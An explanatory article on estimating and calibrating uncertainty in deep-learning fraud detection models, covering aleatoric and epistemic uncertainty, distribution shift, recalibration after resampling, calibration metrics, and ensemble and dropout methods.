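# Uncertainty estimation in deep learning for fraud detection: when a model should flag that it is unsure

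## How fraud decisions are made and what it means for a model to be unsure

Fraud detection means finding the few dishonest cases among a bank's payments, an insurer's claims or a lender's applications. Most large institutions use a statistical model to do the first sorting. The model takes the recorded facts of a case and returns a fraud score, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when fraud is more likely. Some of these models use deep learning, which means they are neural networks with many layers, trained on past cases whose outcomes the institution has recorded.

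According to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026), institutions rarely rely on a single cut-off for fraud scores. They approve cases below a lower threshold, block cases above an upper one and send the rest to an analyst. Uncertainty estimation tries to improve on this by giving each case a second number that measures how far to trust the score. When trust is low, the system flags the case for a person to review before anyone acts. The main practical question is whether the second number adds any information beyond the score itself. The answer depends on where in the process the score is produced and on what "unsure" means.

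### One payment, from authorisation to chargeback

A thief might buy a card number and, a week later, use it to pay €180 for headphones at an online shop. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes five layers of control for such a payment, based on an industrial partner's system. In the first, the terminal (here the shop's payment page) queries a server at the card issuer. Within a few milliseconds, the server checks the card's status, the balance, the spending limit and the number of attempts, and also the PIN if there is a chip to read. In the second layer, the issuer applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. One example denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. Because these rules refuse payments outright, they have to be quick and raise very few false alarms. The headphone payment passes both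 layers, and the issuer authorises it.

The system looks at history only at this point, adding features such as the customer's average spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. The third layer is another set of hand-written rules, which assign scores. For example, a payment made on a different continent less than an hour after the previous one might get 0.95. The fourth layer is the trained model, which can pick up combinations of features that no investigator has thought of. Suppose it gives the headphone purchase a score of 0.45. The riskiest payments become alerts for the fifth layer, the investigators, who call the cardholder and mark each payment genuine or fraudulent. If a payment is fraudulent, they block the card and check its other recent payments.

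In this design the model runs after authorisation, so a high score can protect the next payment but not the headphones purchase. Other systems run the model first. In *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, the rules take the model's score and the payment's features and return one of three actions: accept, alert or decline. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes the same order in retail banking. The order matters because several uncertainty methods run a network many times for each case, and a bank that must answer the shop in milliseconds has far less time for that than one that scores the payment afterwards.

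If nobody raises an alert, the cardholder has to notice the fraud and dispute the payment with her bank. In the process Visa describes for merchants, the bank sends the dispute to the merchant's card processor, which forwards it to the merchant. The merchant then either accepts the loss or responds with evidence. The bank's debit against the merchant is called a chargeback. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, card networks typically allow 120 days from the payment to open a dispute, and longer for travel and event tickets. If the merchant contests the dispute, the cardholder's bank usually takes another 60 to 75 days to decide.

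*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that, in one real system, the issuer had blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Payments that nobody disputes count as genuine by default once enough time has passed. The records used to train the next model therefore arrive late (label delay), and earlier decisions affect which true outcomes they include (selective labels).

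### What a small error rate does to the review queue

The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraudulent, and in card payments it is tiny. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* reports about 17.06 million frauds among 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, a base rate of 0.015%. For remote payments, mostly online, the rate was 0.068%.

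To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a rounder, higher fraud rate. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.2%, or 2,000, are fraudulent, and raises an alert whenever the score exceeds some threshold. An alert on a legitimate payment is a false positive, and a fraud that raises no alert is a false negative. Recall is the share of frauds that raise an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud. If recall is 80%, 1,600 frauds reach an analyst and 400 are missed. The number of alerts analysts review then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, which is the share of the 998,000 legitimate payments that raise an alert.

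| False-positive rate | False alarms | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,900 | 51,500 | 3.1% |
| 1% | 9,980 | 11,580 | 13.8% |
| 0.1% | 998 | 2,598 | 61.6% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, six out of seven alerts are false. Reviewing every alert at ten minutes each would take one analyst 1,930 hours, or about 240 working days. At the European fraud rate for remote payments, the same model's precision would be about 5%, and at the rate for all card payments, it would be about 1%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not reveal this problem, because a bank that approved every payment would be right 99.8% of the time.

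Analysts cannot review that many cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may ignore further ones after too many false alarms. They therefore define the day's alerts as the *k* riskiest payments, where *k* is the number the team can check. The same investigators would have to review payments flagged as uncertain. A system that flagged 1% of payments as uncertain would add up to 10,000 cases to the queue in the example, and with a fixed team each would displace another case. Flagging is worthwhile only if the cases it adds contain more costly mistakes than the cases it displaces.

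### Three situations that all get called "unsure"

The literature uses the word "uncertainty" loosely. *FAA Framework* (2025), which tests a language model as a fraud investigator, calls the borderline cases where a detection model is least confident the "uncertainty region". In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest way to share work with people as setting a threshold on an uncertainty estimate, above which the model makes no prediction and a person decides. This description doesn't specify what the estimate measures, and a model could be unsure about the headphones, which scored 0.45, for quite different reasons.

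The bank may have seen several thousand payments like this one (new device, late evening, electronics, three times the customer's usual spending), of which 45% were fraud. In that case, the score is as good as the available data allow, and several thousand more examples would again be about 45% fraud. The uncertainty that remains is called aleatoric uncertainty. It exists because fraudulent and legitimate payments can look the same in the data, as when a thief and a customer buying a birthday present make similar purchases.

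The shop might instead have opened last month, so that the bank has only a dozen payments to it on record. An engineer trains five networks on the same data from different random starting points. All five fit the past equally well, but for the headphones they return 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.85. The average is again 0.45, but this time it doesn't reflect an observed frequency. There are too few payments to determine the answer, so the estimates vary with the networks' starting points. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge and which more relevant data could reduce.

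A short formula separates the two. Let *p* be the fraud probability under one plausible model, and count the outcome as 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. If every plausible model gets equal weight, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

total variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across the models

The first part is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. If all five networks return 0.45, the parts are 0.2475 and 0. With the five scattered scores, they are 0.1345 and 0.1130, which also add up to 0.2475. Anyone who sees only the average score cannot tell the two payments apart. The split is an estimate, and if the five networks all make the same errors, the epistemic part will be too low.

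That weakness matters most for a payment unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a thief uses a payment method that the bank launched this week, so the case combines values that never occurred together before. All five networks might return 0.02, because they learned from the same records and can extrapolate in the same direction. The payment then looks safe, and the networks barely disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Deep Learning* (Habibpour, Gharoun and colleagues, 2021) gives as a main reason for estimating uncertainty that fraudsters keep changing tactics and deep networks tend to be confident even on cases that the process behind the training data did not generate. This uncertainty is also epistemic, since labelled examples would reduce it. But a method that looks for middling scores or disagreement between models can miss it, so a bank may need a separate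 measure of how far a case lies from the training data.

Habibpour and colleagues also connect epistemic uncertainty to the rarity of fraud. A model that has seen few frauds will be less reliable on fraud than on legitimate payments. In the example above, a million payments contain 2,000 frauds. If those frauds span forty schemes, the model has an average of fifty examples of each.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the bank records. If it added the location of the customer's phone, the payments that were 45% fraudulent might separate into one group near 2% and another near 90%. "Aleatoric" therefore means irreducible with the present columns, and does not imply that the outcome is random. An analyst's phone call adds information about a single payment, as an extra column would, so review can help even when more training data would not. The call settles the payment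 in both cases, but its answer is a useful training example mainly when the uncertainty is epistemic, because the model then lacks examples of that kind.

### Three ways for the data to change

Unfamiliar cases become common when conditions change from those reflected in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model now receives and the data used to train or calibrate it (adjust its scores to match observed frequencies). It comes in three forms.

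The mix of transactions can change while the probability that a transaction with given features is fraudulent stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people moved much of their shopping online, so card fraud models suddenly received far more internet purchases, including many by customers who had rarely made one. This is covariate shift if an online purchase with given features is still as likely to be fraudulent as before.

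The fraud rate can also change while fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before. This is usually called label shift, or prior shift. After a breach at a large retailer, for example, thieves might use twice as many stolen cards in the same ways they always have. Scores that were correct as probabilities would then be too low, because a larger share of payments would be fraudulent.

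What fraud looks like can also change, so that the same features indicate a different risk, which is called concept shift. For example, according to the EBA and ECB, the share of fraudulent European credit transfers in which the fraudster manipulated the payer into sending the money rose from 55% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. In such a scam, the real customer may well log in from their usual device with the right password, so a model that learned to associate those signs with legitimate transfers will give the transfer a low fraud score. The fraud literature more often uses the term "concept drift", which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues apply to changes in customers' habits as well as in fraudsters' strategies, so a reported "drift" can be any of the three kinds of shift.

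### The public data sets and the models trained on them

Banks seldom release transaction records, so research relies heavily on a few public data sets. The ULB data, from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, contain 284,807 European card transactions from two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. Nearly all the columns are anonymised. IEEE-CIS, which the payments company Vesta supplied for a 2019 competition, has about 590,000 labelled online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Bank Account Fraud (BAF) is a suite of six synthetic data sets that researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai modelled on real bank account applications. Each has a million rows and a fraud rate of about 1%. Elliptic covers some 204,000 Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps. About 2% are labelled illicit, and most are unlabelled. An extension, Elliptic++, adds data on wallets.

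All four datasets have fraud rates well above that of European card payments, so a model's precision on them will usually be higher than a card issuer could expect from it. The ULB data also cover only two days, too short a period to show how fraud changes over months. Accuracy is a poor measure on these datasets because a model can score highly without detecting any fraud. Habibpour and colleagues cite an earlier neural network that reached 99.72% and 99.67% accuracy on the ULB data with two ways of resampling the classes, but approving every transaction would score 99.83% if the test set kept the natural fraud rate.

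Much of the work on these tables does not use neural networks. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, remain a common choice for data in rows and columns. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* includes XGBoost, a widely used version, among its five standard models for real card transactions. Habibpour and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on the ULB data in which XGBoost and random forests, another tree method, outperformed two kinds of neural network. Some of the evidence on flagging therefore comes from trees. It also applies to neural networks when a method needs only a score, as thresholds and calibration do, but not to Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random units inside a neural network.

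## Turning a fraud score into a probability

A bank can read the headphone payment's score of 0.45 as a 45% risk of fraud only if about 45% of payments with that score are fraudulent. Approving the €180 purchase would then have an expected cost of €81, far more than a phone call to the cardholder. But suppose the bank's engineers had removed 99 of every 100 legitimate payments from the training data. The same score would then correspond to a fraud probability of about 0.8% and an expected loss of €1.46, and the aleatoric uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), would fall from 0.2475 to 0.008. Any rule that uses these scores to weigh costs or measure uncertainty therefore requires them to be calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

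### Why raw scores miss the true frequencies

Most classification networks learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true outcome. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing their scores closer to 0 or 1. Its scores on new cases also become more extreme, although those cases are no easier to predict, so the network becomes overconfident. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, followed an image classifier through 200 passes over its training data. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, was lowest at around pass 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. A second image model and a language model fine-tuned on exam questions showed the same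 pattern.

None of these models scored transactions, but fraud networks usually minimise the same penalty, and so do many boosted trees. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested tree models on five tabular datasets and found that increasing the number of boosting rounds from 10 to 500 raised the ECE from 0.061 to 0.125. Random forests, which average independently grown trees, became better calibrated as Liu added trees.

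Engineers often add a second distortion on purpose by giving fraud more weight in training than it has among the bank's payments, which tends to make the scores too high. They do this because, with 2,000 frauds among a million payments, a network can reach a low penalty while learning little about fraud. Training on every legitimate payment is also slow. Undersampling addresses both problems by discarding most of the legitimate cases at random. Oversampling repeats the frauds or adds artificial ones. SMOTE, the best-known method, creates artificial frauds by interpolating between a recorded fraud and similar recorded frauds. Cost weighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the penalty for errors on fraud.

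### Undoing undersampling with a formula

For undersampling, the size of the error follows from counting. Take a large group of payments with the same features, of which a share *p* are fraud. The engineers keep all the frauds and a random share *b* of the legitimate payments, so the group's legitimate share shrinks from 1 − *p* to *b*(1 − *p*). A network that fits this sample perfectly gives the group the score

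*s* = *p* / (*p* + *b*(1 − *p*))

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = *b*·*s* / (*b*·*s* − *s* + 1)

With *s* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.01, the numerator is 0.009 and the denominator is 0.109, so *p* is about 0.083. A score of 0.9 means nine frauds for each legitimate payment in the training sample. Each of those legitimate payments represents 100 in the original data, so the true ratio is 9 frauds to 100 legitimate payments, and the probability of fraud is 9/109, or about 8.3%.

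Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, credit the formula to *Calibrating probability with undersampling for unbalanced classification*, a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo, Caelen, Johnson and Bontempi. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive it from Bayes' rule and describe undersampling as a "warping" of the probabilities. For *b* = 0.01 the warping looks like this:

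| True fraud probability | Score after undersampling |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.99 |

Undersampling spreads out the low probabilities and squeezes those of 10% or more into the top tenth of the scale. A bank that blocked payments scoring above 0.92 because it thought they were almost certainly fraud would block some that had a 90% chance of being legitimate.

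In theory the formula also covers two other kinds of rebalancing. Repeating every fraud 100 times or multiplying the penalty for errors on frauds by 100 changes the odds exactly as keeping one legitimate payment in 100 does, so *b* is 1/100 in both cases.

The formula assumes that the network fits the undersampled data without error, so it does not correct any overconfidence from training. Phelps and colleagues simulated cases with known probabilities and a mean rate of 0.22%, close to the 0.2% in the running example. When the model's estimates were too close to 0 and 1, the formula's typical error was 0.88 percentage points, four times the base rate. SMOTE breaks another of the formula's assumptions, that resampling changes only how common the rare class is. Liu applied the equivalent formula to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, and the average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On the largest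 table it more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu suggests that interpolated cases also change what the rare class looks like, which no adjustment for frequency alone can reverse.

### Learning the correction from held-out cases

The alternative is to learn a map from scores to probabilities. This requires labelled cases that the model did not train on and that have the natural fraud rate, because a map fitted to rebalanced cases would reproduce the distortion. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) fits its maps on a validation set and tests them on data from a later period, which is closer to how a bank would use them than testing on a random split. Even then, a map reflects the fraud in the period used to fit it.

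Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the score's log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which a network computes just before the score itself. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number *T*, which the engineer chooses to minimise the prediction penalty on the held-out cases. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The method suits networks that long training has made overconfident, and fitting one number takes few labelled cases.

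Temperature scaling cannot undo rebalancing. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 0.5 whatever *T* is, but after undersampling with *b* = 0.01 it should fall to 0.01. Lowering an inflated score of 0.3 requires a *T* below 1, which also pushes a score of 0.9 higher. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared calibration methods on five classifiers that predict which customers will leave a telecoms company, with 15 random seeds each. Temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with class weights, while isotonic regression worked best for four of the five classifiers. Customer departures are far more common than fraud, but the failure comes from the class weights.

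Platt scaling adds the missing shift. It fits a logistic regression with two numbers, *a* and *c*:

log-odds of *p* = *a* + *c*·*x*

Platt scaling can reverse undersampling exactly if its input is the score's log-odds, because the correction just adds ln *b*, where *b* is the fraction of legitimate transactions kept. For *b* = 0.01, that is −4.6. But engineers often use the score itself as the input. Phelps and colleagues prove that this version cannot calibrate a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly, and in their simulation it severely underestimated the probabilities of the cases most likely to be positive. It works when the model squeezes its estimates towards 0.5 along an S-shaped curve.

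Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the held-out cases by score and fits the step function that comes closest to the outcomes without decreasing. Suppose five equal groups, in order of score, have fraud rates of 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.2%, 3% and 20%. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 0.3%. Because the method uses only the order of the scores, it gives the same probabilities when undersampling changes the scores but keeps their order.

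Isotonic regression, which fits a step function from scores to probabilities, is least reliable at the highest scores, where fraud teams look most. If the six highest-scoring held-out cases all happen to be fraud, every later payment in that range gets a fraud probability of exactly 1. Payments on the same step also get the same probability and can no longer be ranked against each other, which can change how many cases a bank reviews. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested calibration on 15 imbalanced tabular datasets, including the ULB card data, using a method that refers a case to a person unless exactly one label remains plausible. For boosted trees, isotonic regression raised the share of referred cases from 34% to 46%, while Platt scaling left it at 34%.

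### How many fraud labels calibration needs

The number of frauds in the calibration set matters far more than the number of payments. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a planning rule that estimating a small rate *p* to within a relative error *r* takes about 4/(*r*²*p*) cases. A sample of that size contains about 4/*r*² events, so an engineer needs about 16 events for ±50%, 64 for ±25% and 400 for ±10%. The paper applies the rule to false alarms, but the arithmetic is the same for frauds. The rule sets a minimum for Platt scaling, which has to get at least the overall fraud rate right.

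Isotonic regression needs many more frauds because it estimates a separate fraud rate for each step. The table compares the methods using simulations by Phelps and colleagues. It gives the typical error (root mean squared), in percentage points, for an overconfident model after undersampling. The "smooth curve" is a version of Platt scaling that uses a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

| Positives in calibration set | Base rate | Formula | Platt on log-odds | Smooth curve on log-odds | Isotonic |
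|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 220 | 0.22% | 0.88 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.082 |
| about 2,080 | 2.08% | 5.7 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| about 2,200 | 0.22% | 0.88 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| about 11,090 | 11.1% | 12.1 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| about 20,800 | 2.08% | 5.7 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling somewhere between 2,200 and 11,000 positive cases. Liu's five tables roughly fit this range. Isotonic regression beat Platt scaling only on the table with the most positives (1,915) and lost on the other four, which had 34 to 1,586. Phelps and colleagues recommend the smooth curve when an engineer does not know how the model errs, and it matched or beat both methods in every comparison. With a few hundred confirmed frauds, though, it did no better than Platt scaling on the log-odds, which is simpler and easier to check.

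### Why a low ECE can mean very little

To compute the ECE, an engineer sorts cases into bins by score, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compares each bin's mean score with its fraud rate:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |fraud rate in bin − mean score in bin|

Binned calibration error compares the mean score in each bin with the fraud rate there, so a model that gives every payment the base rate gets a perfect 0, even though it cannot separate fraud from legitimate payments. If 1% of payments are fraud and the model predicts 1% for all of them, they all land in one bin, where the mean score and the fraud rate are both 1%. *JUCAL* (2026) also criticizes the measure for this weakness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that under every calibration measure known before it, predicting the average for everyone gives an error at least as low as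 reporting the true probabilities.

Because the ECE weights each bin by its number of cases, it also hides errors in the small, high-scoring bins, where they are most expensive. Suppose a model gives 50 of 10,000 cases a score of 0.9, and 30 of them are fraud. A bank that blocks these payments is wrong 40% of the time, although the score implies 10%. The gap between the score and the actual fraud rate is 0.3, but the bin holds only 0.5% of the cases, so it adds 0.0015 to the ECE.

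The lowest bin carries nearly all the weight in the expected calibration error (ECE), but the ECE can miss large errors even there. With ten bins, payments scored 0.001 and 0.09 fall into the same bin. If a model scores 5,000 payments at 0 and another 5,000 at 0.02, but 2% of the first group and none of the second are fraudulent, it has ranked the two groups backwards. Yet the bin's mean score and fraud rate are both 1%, so the ECE is 0.

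The sparse upper bins are noisy. A bin with 20 cases and a true fraud rate of 10% will often contain one or three frauds instead of the expected two, and because the ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) uses simulated models to show that this bias is worse for better-calibrated models, which makes small improvements hard to measure. Bins with equal numbers of cases reduce the noise. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) proposes giving the majority class less weight. Neither change stops a constant prediction from scoring well.

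### Checks that work when fraud is rare

The Brier score and log loss judge each prediction against its own outcome, so they also reward a model for telling frauds apart from legitimate payments. With *y* equal to 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

log loss = −average of [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. For example, three models might score the same 10,000 cases, 100 of which are fraud. The first predicts 1% for every case. The second predicts 90% for 50 cases, of which 30 are fraud, and 0.7% for the rest, which is their actual fraud rate. The third is the second after recalibration, which lowers the prediction for those 50 cases to 60%.

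| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0560 |
| 50 cases at 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0086 | 0.0466 |
| Same 50 cases at 0.6 | 0 | 0.0082 | 0.0450 |

Expected calibration error ranks the useless model above the second model and level with the third, while the other two measures rank all three correctly.

Brier score and ECE can also disagree in published results. *PREF-Gate* (2026), a fraud detector for networks of linked accounts and reviews, had a better Brier score on the YelpChi review data than a rival method, ConsisGAD (0.075 against 0.096), but its ECE was about twice as high (0.108 against 0.052). *PREF-Gate* used no calibration map. A good Brier score with a high ECE suggests that the model separates cases well but that recalibration could improve its probabilities.

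A Brier score means little without a baseline. A model that predicts the base rate *p* for every transaction scores *p*(1 − *p*). At 0.2% fraud that is about 0.002, close to the perfect score of 0, even though the model can't tell fraud from legitimate transactions. In *CredWise* (2026), a lending study, 15.75% of borrowers in the test period defaulted, so predicting that rate for everyone would have scored 0.1327. Platt-style calibration cut a boosted-tree model's score from 0.2157, much worse than this baseline, to 0.1273, which is 4% better.

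At very low base rates, log loss is usually more sensitive than the Brier score. For a payment that turns out to be fraud, predictions of 0.1% and 1% give almost the same squared error, 0.998 and 0.980, but log losses of 6.9 and 4.6. In simulations by Phelps and colleagues at a 0.22% rate, with a perfect base model and 100,000 calibration cases, all six methods had the same Brier score to three digits, though their typical errors ranged from zero to 0.08 percentage points. Their log losses differed, but only by 0.7% between best and worst. A single fraud with a predicted probability of exactly 0 makes log loss infinite, so researchers replace zeros with a tiny number, and the choice of number can affect the result. *RCProb* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵, while Phelps and colleagues use 0.00001.

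Both measures average over all cases, so a bank also has to check the scores where its decision changes. Suppose it sends payments with a probability between 5% and 10% to an analyst, and 400 held-out payments fall in that range with a mean predicted probability of 7%. If 12 of them are fraud, the observed rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The predictions are too high, and analysts are reviewing payments that are safer than the bank thinks. With 40 payments and one fraud, the interval would run from about 0.4% to 13%, and the bank could not tell whether 7% was right. For the 50 cases scored 0.9, the interval is 46% to 72%, so even that small group is enough to show that the score is too high.

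Public datasets rarely contain enough frauds to check calibration in detail. If a researcher holds out a third of the 492 frauds in the ULB data and divides them evenly among ten score ranges, each range has about 16, enough to estimate its fraud rate to within about ±50%. Fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted probability makes better use of so few frauds. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 indicate good calibration, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If a model's only fault were undersampling at *b* = 0.01, the slope would be 1 and the intercept −4.6.

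Where even that is too demanding, a bank can calibrate using only legitimate payments, which it observes in abundance. Berlin converts scores into false-positive rates, so that a given threshold corresponds to the same rate each time a team retrains the model. On the ULB data, with 59,706 legitimate payments for calibration, the false-positive rate on new payments was within 2.3% of its target for targets between 10% and 0.1%. At a target of 0.01%, 13 of 139,315 legitimate payments raised an alarm, a rate of 0.0093% with an interval from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. This method lets a bank predict how many false alarms it will have to review, but it does not give the probability that a particular payment is fraud, so it cannot replace probability calibration in a rule that compares expected losses.

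### What rebalancing costs and what it gains

Researchers who propose rebalancing methods have rarely checked how those methods affect predicted probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE-type methods and found that none reported a calibration measure.

Liu tested how rebalancing affects calibration, using random forests and boosted trees on five public tables whose ratio of majority to minority cases ranged from 1.9 to 70. Each result averages ten seeds of five-fold cross-validation, with the classes rebalanced to equal size. The mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with repeated minority cases and 0.186 with undersampling. Class weights shifted the models far less than the theory predicts, which is a reason not to apply the correction formula automatically. Calibrating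 the SMOTE models afterwards reduced their ECE to 0.021 with Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression, both lower than without rebalancing.

Undersampling did the most harm on the dataset with 70 negatives per positive, where it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the size of the training set, which undersampling had cut to about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But since both samples were balanced, the comparison cannot separate the effect of having few cases from the effect of a false base rate. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict about 0.5 for every case, and with 1.4% positives that alone would give an ECE of nearly 0.49.

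Rebalancing might still be worthwhile if it improved the ranking of cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that undersampling pulls low probabilities further apart, so estimation errors are less likely to rank two payments in the wrong order. But it also leaves fewer training cases, which makes the errors larger, so the net effect depends on the data. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, 5% of them positive, full balancing raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75 on the 89% of test points where the theory predicted a gain.

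Larger studies of recorded data have mostly failed to find such a benefit. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes a 2024 comparison of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, in which random over- and undersampling generally did not improve ranking and made the models overestimate risk. Andersen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 using ten clinical data sets with more than 600,000 patients. A 2022 study of logistic regression found that rebalancing improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold did. These studies used medical data, however, and Liu did find that SMOTE slightly improved ranking. For a bank that can choose its own thresholds, the main remaining reason to undersample is to save computing time, and the bank then has to calibrate the model.

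Calibration can fail. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026), one of the few studies to measure calibration on fraud, tested a detector in ten configurations with eight seeds each, after logistic calibration. It measured ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random legitimate case. The expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.09 wherever the AUROC was at least 0.94, but between 0.18 and 0.37 wherever the AUROC was below 0.88. Weak ranking alone does not explain the larger errors, because a detector that gave every case the base rate of fraud would rank poorly and still be well calibrated. The calibration map probably did not carry over to the harder cases. A bank would detect this problem only by checking calibration separately on the kinds of payment where its model performs poorly.

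Even a perfect calibration map uses only the score, so it cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

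## Estimating the model's uncertainty with ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

The headphone payment's score doesn't show whether other networks that fit the bank's records equally well would have produced the same result. To find out, an engineer needs a set of such networks. Methods for estimating uncertainty differ mainly in how they obtain that set and how much computation they use.

### Averaging over every plausible network

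Bayesian statistics offers a recipe that uses every possible network at once. Let *w* stand for the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The engineer starts from a prior *p*(*w*), which expresses how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive and usually favours small weights. The recorded cases then turn the prior into a posterior:

*p*(*w* | data) ∝ *p*(*w*) × product over cases of *p*(outcome | features, *w*)

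Settings of the weights that gave a high probability to what happened become more plausible. The fraud probability of a new payment *x* is an average over all of them, weighted by plausibility:

*P*(fraud | *x*, data) = average of *p*(fraud | *x*, *w*) over the posterior

If the plausible weight settings give similar answers for a payment, epistemic uncertainty about that payment is low. Simeone and Romano (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that, under suitable conditions, the posterior narrows around the best-fitting weights as the number of training cases grows.

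Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network. The dropout network that Habibpour and colleagues applied to card payments is small by current standards, with 385 inputs and hidden layers of 256, 64 and 16 units, yet it has about 116,000 weights. Trying only ten values for each weight would mean evaluating 10 to the power of 116,000 networks. Sampling can approximate the average in principle. One method, Langevin sampling, takes an ordinary training step, adds random noise to the weights and repeats, so that the weights it produces come to resemble draws from the posterior. It needs many steps, and the bank would have to store and run many of the resulting networks.

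Even with exact computation, choosing a prior would still be a problem. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that a prior chosen for convenience can produce unreasonable uncertainties, and it is hard to say what prior would be sensible for the 116,000 weights of a fraud model.

### Deep ensembles

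A deep ensemble replaces the infinite set of networks with a handful. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the engineer gives *M* networks different random starting weights and trains each one on all the data, shuffled in a different order, using a proper scoring rule such as log loss. Their default is *M* = 5. The ensemble's score is the plain average of the members' scores:

*p̄* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) / *M*

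The method has an optional step, adversarial training, in which each network also trains on copies of the cases with their features changed slightly in the direction that raises the penalty. This suits images better than bank records, where many columns hold categories that can't meaningfully be changed by a small amount.

Random starting weights matter because training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. Tree ensembles often get their variety from bagging, which trains each member on cases drawn at random with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, so if a bank had 2,000 recorded frauds, each network would learn from about 1,260 of them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on such samples made their networks worse. The fraud applications instead add variety by changing the networks' design. Habibpour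 and colleagues trained 30 networks with randomly chosen layer sizes. Salem et al. (2025) trained 50 networks with one or two hidden layers in *From prediction to trust*, a study of 15,420 car insurance claims.

Training and running an ensemble of *M* networks takes *M* times as much computation as one network, and storing it takes *M* times as much space. The members can train and run in parallel because none depends on another. Upkeep may be the larger burden for a bank, since each retraining produces five models to test and store.

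### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout was originally a way to prevent overfitting. Each training step switches off a random share of the units, so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same payment through the network *T* times, with a different random set of units switched off each time. The average of the *T* outputs is the score, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

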